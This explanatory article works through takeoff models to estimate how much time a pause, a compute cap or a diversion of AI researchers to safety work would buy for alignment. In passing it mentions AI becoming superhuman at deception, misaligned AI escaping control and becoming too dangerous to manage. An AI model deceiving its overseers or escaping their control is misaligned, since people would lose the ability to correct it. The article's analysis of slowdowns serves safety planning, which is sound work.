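# How much time for alignment a deliberate AI slowdown would buy, according to takeoff models

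## What do takeoff models assume about how hard developers push?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from speeding up AI research to far exceeding human ability. Takeoff models are small systems of equations, most of them adapted from growth economics, that estimate how long this period will last. The length matters for safety because early in a takeoff, AI systems become very useful for alignment research (getting AI to do reliably what its developers intend), and later they may become too dangerous for developers to manage. The time between these two points is the controllable window.

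A developer could try to widen the window by going slower than it could. The leading developer has some room to do this because of its lead, which is the number of months the nearest rival needs, at its current pace, to reach the leader's present capability. Takeoff models can help estimate whether such a slowdown would add weeks or years, but their published results don't give the answer directly, because in almost all of them no developer slows down.

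### What the models measure

Takeoff models track compute, the arithmetic that a developer's chips carry out, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training an AI system with more compute or better methods tends to make it more capable. Software efficiency, S, is how much capability a unit of compute yields with current algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same test scores with half the operations, S has doubled. The models use effective compute, E, as their measure of capability, where E is training compute multiplied by S. In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gives the example that one FLOP used with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten used with 2020 software.

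This is a strong simplification, because it treats a doubling of S as interchangeable with a doubling of chips and leaves out data. The research institute Epoch AI built its model *GATE* (2025) on the same idea and lists the missing data and the reduction of all algorithmic progress to one dimension among the model's limitations.

Training is only one use of compute. Developers also use it to run AI systems that write code and do research, and to test ideas in experiments before committing to a large training run. The compute used for these tests is called experiment compute. It matters a great deal late in a takeoff, when a company may have millions of AI researchers that need the same chips to test their ideas.

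### The law of motion

All four of the models below let software improve according to some version of a law that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity growth. In one common notation it reads

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency. R is research input, which consists of people, AI systems doing the work of people, and experiment compute. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, so doubling R less than doubles the growth rate. The term $S^{-\beta}$ represents easy ideas running out, so each improvement takes more research as the software gets better. The constant a sets the overall scale, and modelers choose it to match recent progress.

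If only humans do the research, the law implies that research input must grow at a rate of βg/λ for S to keep growing at a steady rate g. If the research workforce stopped growing, software would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

Things change once AI supplies the labor. Davidson and Houlden work through this case in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. They split research input into cognitive labor L and experiment compute C, with $R = L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$ up to constants. They then hold C fixed and make labor proportional to software, L = dS, on the reasoning that better software means more and better AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting both into the law gives

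$$\frac{\dot S}{S} \propto S^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}$$

Better software now speeds up research through λα and slows it down through β. Each doubling of S multiplies the time the next doubling takes by $2^{\beta-\lambda\alpha}$, so progress accelerates when the ratio r = λα/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

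Some made-up numbers show how much depends on whether r is above 1. If λα = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so the time per doubling halves after ten doublings. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer, so the time per doubling nearly triples after ten. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson tried to determine whether r is above or below 1 by comparing the pace of software progress with the growth of the research effort behind it. They concluded that software has probably been improving faster, which suggests acceleration, but their estimate is uncertain enough that r could be below 1.

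When r is above 1, the equation sends S to infinity in a finite time, so modelers add a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden subtract a constant from r at every doubling, so that r reaches zero when software hits its limit. They place that limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. They call this distance a massive uncertainty and say their estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

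### Four models and what each takes for granted

Davidson's 2023 model is the broadest. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, FLOP per dollar, and the dollars developers spend. Human investment in software research, chip research and training runs rises over time at rates the user sets. As effective compute grows, AI automates a growing share of tasks in research and the wider economy, which speeds up progress in software and chips and growth in spending. Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do a fifth of them, and takeoff lasts as long as it takes to cross that gap. The model ignores the lag between developing and deploying a system, along with other delays.

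GATE models the whole economy and derives AI spending rather than assuming it. A single planner, representing society, divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI to maximize consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. As AI automates more work, the return on AI investment rises and the planner invests more. The main constraint is the cost of expanding chip production, which rises steeply with the speed of expansion. The software equation is the law of motion above, with dollars of research spending in place of R. The planner's objective doesn't include the risk that AI escapes control, so that risk gives the planner no reason to slow down.

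The December 2025 version of the *AI Futures Model*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, models one leading company instead of an economy. It fixes in advance how the company's compute and human staff change over time, then calculates how AI adds to them. It also splits the compute among training, experiments and AI coders in fixed percentages. The model has three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. The second ends with an AI that matches the best human researcher in research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers, toward superintelligence. Experiment compute is the bottleneck throughout. As coding becomes more abundant, additional coding helps less and less, and whether progress accelerates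 depends largely on how fast AI taste improves.

Davidson and Houlden's model is the narrowest and the easiest to follow by hand. It starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems thinking 30 times as fast, or 900 times the labor. The pace of software progress jumps by a factor of 2 to 32 (median 8) and from then on depends only on the feedback loop. The model holds compute constant, which Davidson and Houlden call conservative, since a company would probably keep adding chips.

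None of the four models has a variable for the share of labor that works on making AI more capable. In GATE, every dollar of software research raises S, and in Davidson and Houlden's equations, L is by definition the labor that improves software. The models still implicitly include some safety work, because modelers fit the constants to past progress, when some researchers were working on safety. The historical share is therefore built into a or d and stays fixed for the whole takeoff. A company that kept the same proportions while its workforce grew 900-fold would be following the default path.

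### Whether any of them has a setting for restraint

Davidson and Houlden assume no pauses in their scenario to help people understand what is going on, make sure that AI is safe, or assess legal risk.

Davidson's 2023 report also has no setting for how hard developers push, but one of its intermediate steps compares takeoff with and without AI automation. With best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does not speed up research and the economy, and about 5 years if it does. One could very loosely read the 12 years as the length of takeoff in a world that trains ever larger systems but declines to put them to work. The reading is loose because the comparison removes AI labor everywhere, including in chip design and at every rival, which no single developer could do.

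GATE comes closer to having a setting for this, though Epoch AI added it for another purpose. Companies may underinvest in research because they can't capture all of its benefits, and GATE's optional "R&D wedge" represents this by reducing research investment. Epoch AI's documentation describes a wedge of 5 as cutting investment "by 1/5th", but the accompanying equation divides it by five, so the text presumably means a cut to a fifth. Either way, the wedge reduces R in the law of motion, which is where a deliberate slowdown would act too. The closest available result is a run in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* that combines the wedge with investors' uncertainty about how far AI will get and workers' inability to move to jobs that AI can't yet do. Growth was less aggressive, but world output was still growing by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and growth still became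 explosive around full automation. This is weak evidence that cutting research investment slows a takeoff without preventing it, because the run mixes three changes and its results are for economic growth, not months of delay.

The AI Futures Project has done the most to address how hard developers push. The documents supporting its earlier forecasts implied that they allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. In its delayed second-quarter update of 2026, the group made every forecast conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The update also changed the model. In earlier versions, a better algorithm raised capability at once. The new version simulates the leading company's training run, so a software improvement raises capability only after the company has used compute to train with it. The group made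 this change while preparing *Plan A*, its proposal for a slower path to advanced AI, and says it can now estimate the effect of policies that cut the compute available for AI development. So one takeoff model now has a working input for a compute cut, but it has no comparable input for moving researchers to safety work.

### How long takeoff lasts if nobody slows down

The default results are hard to compare because each model uses a different start and end point to measure time. The table gives three of these results.

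| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Default result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson (2023), whole economy | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | Median 2.9 years; 10th to 90th percentile, 0.8 to 12.5 years |
| Davidson (2023), AI research only | AI could readily automate 20% of software and hardware research | AI could readily automate 100% | Median 4.3 years; 10th to 90th percentile, 1.6 to 14.6 years |
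| AI Futures Model (December 2025), Eli Lifland's inputs | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Under 1 year: 26%. Under 3 years: 43% |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI fully automates AI research | 3 years' worth of progress later | Within 1 year: about 60%. Within 4 months: about 40% |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI fully automates AI research | 10 years' worth of progress later | Within 1 year: about 20%. Within 4 months: about 10% |

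GATE doesn't report a takeoff length in this sense. In Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, the economic gains arrive over roughly a decade as AI takes over more and more tasks. The AI Futures Project notes that neither Epoch AI nor Davidson claims that GATE or the 2023 model handles the period after full automation well. That period is the one that matters for a slowdown late in a takeoff. In 2023 Davidson guessed, outside the model's main calculation, that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year.

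Lifland, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, raises his model's chance of reaching superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI automating chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. In the 2026 updates, simulating the training run makes takeoff somewhat slower. Early results from a forthcoming test of research taste also led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast AI taste improves, which makes takeoff faster. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group, sets a minimum of six months between Automated Coder and AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything in a quarter of his simulated takeoffs, because research may include steps that can't be done in parallel, however much labor is available.

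Takeoff may also start sooner than the group thought last winter. Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known forecaster, had put the median date for an Automated Coder in late 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. His inputs to a simpler method from the later update give a similar date. He estimates that AI currently doubles the speed of coding, that the gain beyond 1x doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of about 20x. Growing from a gain of 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. These inputs are guesses about a quantity nobody measures well. The later update cites a study that found a speedup of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though its authors thought that figure too low.

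Davidson and Houlden use "three years of progress" to mean three years at the recent pace from chips and software together, which is a thousandfold increase in effective compute. They assume that software has recently supplied half of all progress, so reaching that increase through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the controllable window opens when AI fully automates AI research and spans three years' worth of total progress, their model gives about a 40% chance that the window lasts four months or less. If it spans ten years' worth, the chance that it is that short is about 10%.

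None of the models estimates how long the window between "very useful" and "too dangerous" AI would last. Davidson's 2023 report says its framework can't predict when AI becomes superhuman at deception, or when misaligned AI could kill everyone. To get a window in months, a reader has to choose a level of effective compute for each threshold and read off the time between them. The models also leave out rival developers. GATE has one planner for the whole world, and the AI Futures Model and Davidson and Houlden's model each follow a single company, so any lead over rivals also has to be assumed separately.

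### A pause, a cap and a diversion as changes to inputs

The models leave out restraint, but adding it takes few changes. Three choices a developer could make each correspond to a change in the law of motion.

A pause sets research input, R, to zero, so software, S, stops growing. If training stops too, E also stays constant. In the equations, a three-month pause therefore adds exactly three months, and development then resumes where it left off. A real pause could differ in two ways. The company may keep receiving chips, and so restart with more compute than it had when it stopped. It may also pause only its training runs while its researchers keep running experiments, in which case R stays above zero and S keeps rising.

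A cap limits the compute available for running experiments, running AI researchers and training the next model. Davidson and Houlden already hold compute constant, so freezing a company's chips on the day AI took over its research would change nothing in their model, and their 60% and 40% figures describe a company under such a freeze. A cap would buy time in their model only if it cut compute below that level. In the other three models compute grows by default, so a freeze alone would slow progress. A sudden cut is harder to represent, because the models differ in how they treat compute that a company has already spent on training.

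A diversion leaves the chips and the researchers in place but changes what the researchers work on. In Davidson and Houlden's notation, L = dS becomes L = sdS, where s is the share of AI labor that stays on capabilities relative to the default. At any given level of software, this slows progress by a factor of $s^{-\lambda\alpha}$. The models have no equation for what the rest of the labor achieves on alignment, so they can be used to estimate the extra time a diversion buys but not the value of the safety work done in that time. If s is zero, R is also zero, so in the law of motion a complete diversion is the same as a pause, except that the AI researchers spend it working on alignment.

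## Why does the same slowdown buy weeks under some assumptions and years under others?

A pause, a cap and a diversion each change the model's equation for software progress in a known way, but the time they add depends on how fast software would have improved without them. That speed depends mostly on the pace of progress when AI takes over the research and on the returns to research, r, which determine whether the pace then rises or falls. The evidence on r is weak, and published ranges run from well below 1 to well above it.

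### What r does to successive doublings

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson explain r with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which produces one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. In this case, progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

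If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings, including the first, take eight months in total, at which point software would in theory be infinitely good.

Progress speeds up if each doubling of software takes less than twice as much research as the last, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last, so the time it takes changes by a factor of $2^{1/r-1}$. In the slowing case r is about 0.63, and in the accelerating case it is about 1.7.

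### Ten doublings at three values of r

The numbers that follow are illustrative arithmetic, not the output of a published model. Suppose that software must double ten times, an improvement of about a thousandfold, to cross the controllable window, and that at the start it is improving at a pace of one doubling a month. Let a = 1 − 1/r. By the rule above, the pace at software level S is $S^a$ doublings a month. Adding up the time spent at every level between 1 and $2^{10}$ gives a crossing time of

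$$T = \frac{1-2^{-10a}}{a \ln 2}\ \text{months}$$

At r = 2, ten doublings take about 2.8 months. At r = 1, the pace never changes, so they take ten months. At r = 0.7, they take about 62 months, or just over five years.

If the developer halves all its research input, both AI labor and experiment compute, for the whole crossing, the pace should fall by less than half, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. If the pace falls by a factor of √2, the slowdown factor N, which is how many times longer the same progress takes, is about 1.41. If the crossing would otherwise take T months, the developer gains (N − 1)T, or about 0.41T months.

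| Returns to research (r) | Months to cross, no slowdown | Months gained by halving research input | Months gained by a three-month halt | Months gained by a limit of one doubling a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 62 | 26 | 3 | 0 |

A proportional slowdown adds the least time when takeoff is fastest. Halving research input adds about five weeks at r = 2, but two years at r = 0.7, where the developer already has five years. A halt adds the same amount of time at any r, because r drops out of the calculation when research input is zero. A three-month halt always adds three months, which at r = 2 more than doubles the time available.

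Under the same square-root rule, a developer that wanted to gain three months through a proportional cut instead would have to cut research input by 77% at r = 2, 41% at r = 1 and 9% at r = 0.7. A developer that doesn't know r therefore can't predict how much time a given cut will gain, though it can predict how much a halt will gain, at least until a rival catches up.

The last column of the table shows the effect of a speed limit, one of Eth and Davidson's preliminary policy proposals. AI companies would commit to keeping software progress below some threshold, such as five times its recent pace, unless they had specific protections in place. If the limit equals the starting pace, the crossing takes at least ten months. That adds 7.2 months at r = 2 and nothing at r = 1 or below, where the pace never exceeds the limit. The limit therefore adds time only when takeoff accelerates, which is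 when the developer most needs it. But the company would have to measure its own software progress quickly and accurately, and Eth and Davidson describe current understanding of that progress as spotty. At r = 2, the last five of the ten doublings take less than two weeks in total, so a company that noticed the acceleration halfway through would have very little time to respond.

Progress can start fast even in the slow cases. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They think this may be close to the current yearly gain from software, chips and spending combined, and it would come when AI could already automate AI research. They warn that plans for a pause around then should account for this, because progress would continue even if hardware stopped growing.

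### How much the example exaggerates

The example overstates the spread because it uses the simplest relation between r and the pace of progress. That relation leaves out the penalty for researchers getting in each other's way, even though the square-root rule for halving research input assumes one. It also treats labor as the only input that matters.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a fuller model than the simple example. Davidson and Houlden multiply 1 − 1/r by λα, the share of a doubling in labor that shows up as faster progress. Their median for λα is 0.3, from a λ of 0.6 and a labor share α of 0.5, and their range is 0.15 to 0.6. At the median, the same ten doublings take 6.2 months at r = 2, 10 months at r = 1 and 16 months at r = 0.7. Using their λ for the loss of speed, halving all research input would gain about 3.2, 5.2 and 8.3 months respectively.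 The largest gain is less than three times the smallest, compared with more than 20 times in the simple example.

The time gained again varies widely across Davidson and Houlden's range for r, which runs from 0.4 to 3.6. At 3.6, the crossing takes about 5 months and halving gains less than 3 months. At 0.4, it takes almost 6 years and halving gains about 3 years. With their exponents, r has to be well below 1 for a proportional slowdown to buy years.

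The starting pace matters at least as much, and the example fixes it at one doubling a month. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. With their 2-fold to 32-fold speedup from full automation, the first doubling could take anywhere from six weeks to three days. At their median r of 1.2, ten doublings would take about 13 months with the smallest speedup, 3 months with the median and 24 days with the largest. Halving research input would gain about 6.5 months, 7 weeks and 12 days respectively. A fast starting pace is the most direct way for a slowdown to gain only weeks, and it doesn't require an unusually high r. A three-month halt would still gain three months, whatever the speedup.

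These calculations hold r constant and ignore growth in compute. They show how a model's inputs translate into time, but those inputs are uncertain.

### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers can't observe r directly because AI has not yet automated AI research, so they infer it from past software progress and the human effort behind it. They assume that research by AI will work like past research by people, only in greater quantity. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay the acceleration this inference predicts.

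Eth and Davidson collect estimates from several fields.

| Evidence | Estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Image recognition, training efficiency, 2012–2022 | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile, 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in the use of training data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

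Eth and Davidson put the most weight on image recognition, where Epoch AI fitted a model to data on efficiency and on the number of researchers in the field. Even there, the range includes values below 1. The figure for algorithms in general is much cruder. It is a median efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by a growth rate of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and they advise treating it with particular caution.

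From these numbers, their best guess for r is 1 to 4. This is higher than the image recognition estimate alone would suggest, because they think training efficiency leaves out some kinds of progress. Better fine-tuning and tools multiply the gains from better training, and new capabilities are worth more than doing old tasks more efficiently. Each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two. They then lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments, and each new scale of hardware gave them new easy ideas to try.

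Davidson and Houlden apply these adjustments to a starting estimate of 1.4 for r. They double it to 2.8 for improved capabilities, raise it to about 4 for gains after the main training run, and lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing. Next they reduce it to 1.7 because the scale of hardware stays fixed. For that step they compare two estimates of how long the efficiency of image recognition took to double, 9 months from Epoch AI and 16 months from OpenAI, which measured it at a fixed level of performance. Finally they subtract 0.5 for the easy improvements that developers will have used up by 2030, which leaves 1.2. They treat values between 0.4 and 3.6 as possible, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1.

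The result depends heavily on the individual steps. The first doubling, for instance, is based on estimates of 1.7 from toy machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the final estimate falls to about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden check their estimate by counting only gains in the efficiency of running AI, and get an r of 1 to 2. But that check leaves out the reductions for fixed compute and fixed hardware, so it supports acceleration at constant compute less than it seems to.

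The data also have problems. Counting researchers ignores changes in their average quality. The best estimate comes from image recognition, while the first AI to automate research will probably build on language models. Eth and Davidson report that a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI found returns at least as high for language models. The dependence on growing compute is harder to settle because few past periods had fixed compute.

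### What happens near the limits of software

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit, and acceleration stops when r reaches 1, well before the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in doublings. With the limit 11 factors of ten away, the middle of their range, that is just under two factors of ten. If r starts at 2, acceleration lasts for half the distance.

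In the simple example, these falling returns widen the gap between fast and slow takeoffs. With the limit 11 factors of ten away, or about 37 doublings, the crossing takes about 3 months instead of 2.8 at an initial r of 2, about 15 months instead of 10 at an initial r of 1, and about 175 months instead of 62 at 0.7. The fast case finishes its ten doublings before r has fallen far, while in the slow cases the falling returns further slow progress that was already slowing. A software limit this far away therefore does little to slow a fast takeoff, and a proportional slowdown still buys little time there.

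Davidson and Houlden say their rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen long before the limit if further gains require huge experiments, or they might not worsen until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

A bottleneck could also stop an acceleration much earlier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes growth spurts that occur when AI is good at improving only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Suppose two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Total efficiency doubles, then stalls until AI can also improve the other process. Such a spurt might look like the start of a takeoff with a high r but end after one doubling, far short of the ten in the example.

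### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI already contributes enough to research for progress to accelerate without more human researchers or compute. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If AI supplied all of the labor in Davidson and Houlden's model, with experiment compute fixed, this product would equal r. The 2026 estimate can therefore be used as a rough measure of the same feedback under today's partial automation.

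They set the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Each point on the index has taken roughly 15% more effective compute, so the loop can sustain itself only if each point also raises research productivity by at least 15%.

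The observed figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Evidence from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in their own productivity, or about 9% for each of the 16 points. The product is then a little under 0.6, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appear to be strengthening, since recent models have raised research productivity more than early ones did.

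This "not yet" is uncertain because the threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and the estimates in their survey vary widely. Anson Ho published an estimate in 2026 of a tenfold gain a year across all of AI development. If research effort still grew threefold and everything else stayed the same, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% they calculate. An estimate of 2.5-fold progress in the main training phase would instead raise the threshold to about 18%. Research effort may also be growing much faster now than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew faster and progress didn't speed up to match, returns would be lower.

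A more direct test suggests that AI labor still has sharply diminishing returns. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how well AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model at different levels of spending. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results leveled off at a few thousand dollars a run, while spending on people kept producing gains beyond that point. This is one narrow task, and better agents could get further before leveling off.

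Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar threshold using a different model. He compares how much each gain in capability speeds up later research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. If the first effect is larger, small gains amplify one another from one development cycle to the next. In his basic model, changing the amount of compute, money or researcher effort changes the pace of progress but not which effect is larger. A company that halves its research input would therefore progress more slowly, but if its progress was accelerating before, it would still be accelerating.

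Other restraints could change the path itself. Burtsev's model includes the share of AI's contributions that pass testing and review and enter the next system, and lowering that share weakens the feedback. A rule that people must check each improvement before the company uses it would probably lower the share if the checking couldn't keep up. Longer development cycles could also slow progress. If each gain in capability adds twice as much to later research as rising difficulty takes away, and a cycle lasts three months, the extra progress can at most double every three months, however much research the company does. Davidson and Houlden are less confident that training time would hold progress back, because companies could use some of their software gains to shorten training runs. When they add this to their model, the chance of three years' progress within one year barely changes. A minimum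 length for each cycle would prevent companies from shortening cycles this way.

Acceleration can also come from outside software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between different fields of research, and from economic output to research funding. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years. These extra feedback loops can make up for diminishing returns in software. An r of 0.7 therefore implies a 62-month crossing in the example only if the company's compute stays fixed.

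## How much longer does takeoff last on a tenth of the compute?

In Davidson and Houlden's model, a cap adds time only if the company also gives up chips it already has. The AI Futures Project's best guess, given in the research agenda for its *Plan A*, is that takeoff would go 6 times slower on a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The group calls this estimate central to judging any policy that works by limiting compute.

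The estimate covers research and development compute, meaning the chips a company uses to run experiments, run AI researchers and train its best models. Chips that serve customers don't count, so a company could in principle make the cut without switching any chips off. The group assumes the company cuts all three uses by the same proportion.

The factor of 6 comes from comparing two runs between the same pair of capability milestones. In one run, the company's compute and labor freeze when it reaches the first milestone. In the other, its compute falls tenfold at that point and then freezes. A company that would otherwise have kept adding chips also loses that growth, so its total slowdown is greater than a factor of 6.

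### Why older models misjudge a sudden cut

GATE, Davidson's 2023 model and the original AI Futures Model all calculate effective compute by multiplying the total training compute used so far by current software efficiency, S. This causes little trouble while compute grows smoothly. A sudden cut changes how fast the company uses compute, but the models include only the total, so the modeler has to decide what happens to it. Both obvious choices give bad answers.

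Dividing the total by ten overstates the slowdown. It makes capability drop tenfold immediately, as if the company had deleted its best model and had to retrain it with less compute. A real company would keep the model, could go on training it, and would use it to speed up the rest of its research.

The other choice is to keep the existing compute total and let it grow at a tenth of its former rate. The total then barely changes during a short takeoff, but capability keeps rising as fast as software improves. This understates the slowdown, because it applies the gains from each new algorithm to compute the company had already spent.

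Suppose a company has used 100 units of training compute at a software efficiency of 1, and its researchers then double that efficiency. In the older models, effective compute rises from 100 to 200 at once. If the improvement counts only for new training, each new unit counts double, so the company needs 50 more units to reach 200. That takes five months if it uses ten units a month, and 50 months if it uses one.

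The AI Futures Project's fix is to apply software efficiency only to compute that the company spends from now on:

$$\dot E = T\,S$$

T is the training compute spent per month. The growth rate of capability is then $g = TS/E$. If T falls tenfold, g also falls tenfold, but E stays where it was. What happens to g afterwards follows from

$$\frac{\dot g}{g} = h - g$$

where h is the growth rate of TS. Once T is constant again, h is just the growth rate of software. Research slows by less than a factor of ten after the cut, so software now improves faster than capability does. Each unit of training compute becomes worth more relative to what the company has accumulated, and g recovers until capability and software grow at the same rate.

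### The slowdown factor, step by step

Cutting compute by a factor of k reduces research effort by a factor of $k^{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the elasticity of research effort to compute. At ε = 0.5, a tenfold cut reduces research effort about 3.2-fold. As in the law of motion, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Now compare the company that made the cut (subscript c) with one that didn't (subscript d), at the same level of capability E, after growth has settled. Their growth rates are

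$$g_d = \frac{T S_d}{E}, \qquad g_c = \frac{(T/k)\,S_c}{E}$$

The slowdown factor N is the ratio of the two, $N = k\,S_d/S_c$, so $S_c/S_d = k/N$. The company with less compute needs better software to reach the same capability. If k is 10 and N is 5, its software has to be twice as efficient.

Once growth has settled, capability grows at the same rate as software, so the law of motion gives a second expression for N:

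$$N = k^{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{S_c}{S_d}\right)^{\beta}$$

The factor $k^{\varepsilon}$ is the loss of research effort. The other factor appears because the company has already used up more of the easy ideas to get its better software. Substituting k/N for the software ratio and solving for N gives

$$N = k^{(\varepsilon+\beta)/(1+\beta)}$$

E has dropped out, so the slowdown is the same at every level of capability, and the whole crossing takes N times as long.

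If ideas barely get harder to find, β is near zero and N is close to $k^{\varepsilon}$, the factor by which research effort falls. If they get harder very quickly, the company can't make up for the lost compute with better software, so it has to do nearly the same training at a tenth of the speed and N approaches 10.

The same algebra shows how much N differs among the three ways of counting compute. If the past total stays intact, both companies have the same software at the same capability, so N is $k^{\varepsilon}$. If the past total falls tenfold, the company needs software ten times as efficient to reach the same capability. N is then $k^{\varepsilon+\beta}$, and the company also needs time to regain the capability it lost. Both results assume a takeoff too short for the total to grow much. The table shows N for a tenfold cut at ε = 0.5.

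| β | Past total kept | Software applies to new compute only | Past total cut tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 32 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 316 |

With the corrected method, N changes by a factor of only about 1.5 when β changes fourfold. In the ten-doublings example, the crossing times differed by a factor of more than 20 between r = 2 and r = 0.7. The returns to research therefore greatly affect how long takeoff lasts without a compute cut, but have much less effect on how many times longer a cut makes it.

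A rough check supports this. The median values in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* correspond to an ε of 0.6, if the cut reduces AI labor and experiments equally, and an r of 1.2, which implies a β of 0.25. The formula then gives an N of about 4.8, assuming AI researchers in both companies are equally good at the same capability level.

For a smaller cut, such as halving all research and development compute, the formula gives an N of about 1.7 at ε = 0.5 and β = 1. The earlier example, which halved research input, gave a lower N of 1.41 because it slowed research but not training.

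### What the figure of 6 depends on

The derivation assumes that growth has settled and that ε stays the same across a tenfold range of compute. To check the formula, the AI Futures Project put the new training equation into its full model and simulated cuts, drawing the other inputs from its range of estimates. The formula held up fairly well. With median inputs, N was between 5.2 and about 6, depending on the capability level when the cut came. For a cut two years before an Automated Coder, the median was about 5, probably because human labor, which the cut doesn't reduce, still does more of the work at that stage.

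Most of the uncertainty is about the current pace of software progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, which range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Modelers infer β, like r, from past progress and the effort behind it. Faster progress for the same growth in effort therefore implies a lower β, which puts N closer to its minimum.

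Suppose compute is the only research input that matters, it has been growing threefold a year, and ε is 0.5. If software has been improving threefold a year, the formula gives a β of 0.5 and an N of 4.6. N falls to 3.9 if software has been improving tenfold a year, and to 3.6 if it has been improving 60-fold.

The other important input is ε. The AI Futures Project set its current value by polling AI researchers, and assumes that ten times as much experiment compute now raises research effort about 2.5-fold, an ε of 0.4. If ε stayed at 0.4 through takeoff and software were improving tenfold a year, the formula would give an N of only about 3. An N of 6 at that pace would require an ε of about 0.7. The central estimate therefore seems to require compute to limit research more tightly during takeoff than it does today. The AI Futures Model has this property, since even unlimited coding labor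 raises research effort at most 15-fold. If AI researchers turned out to be good at learning more from smaller experiments, a tenfold cut would extend takeoff by much less.

Several simplifications also bias the result, in different directions. The model treats AI progress as one training run that never stops, but real developers sometimes start again from scratch, and some new designs require it. Starting over takes far longer on a tenth of the compute, so a real cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than it does in the model.

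The formula also leaves out the transition after the cut. Capability at first grows ten times more slowly, and the slowdown shrinks to N only as software pulls ahead. In a takeoff lasting weeks, this transition could take up much of the time.

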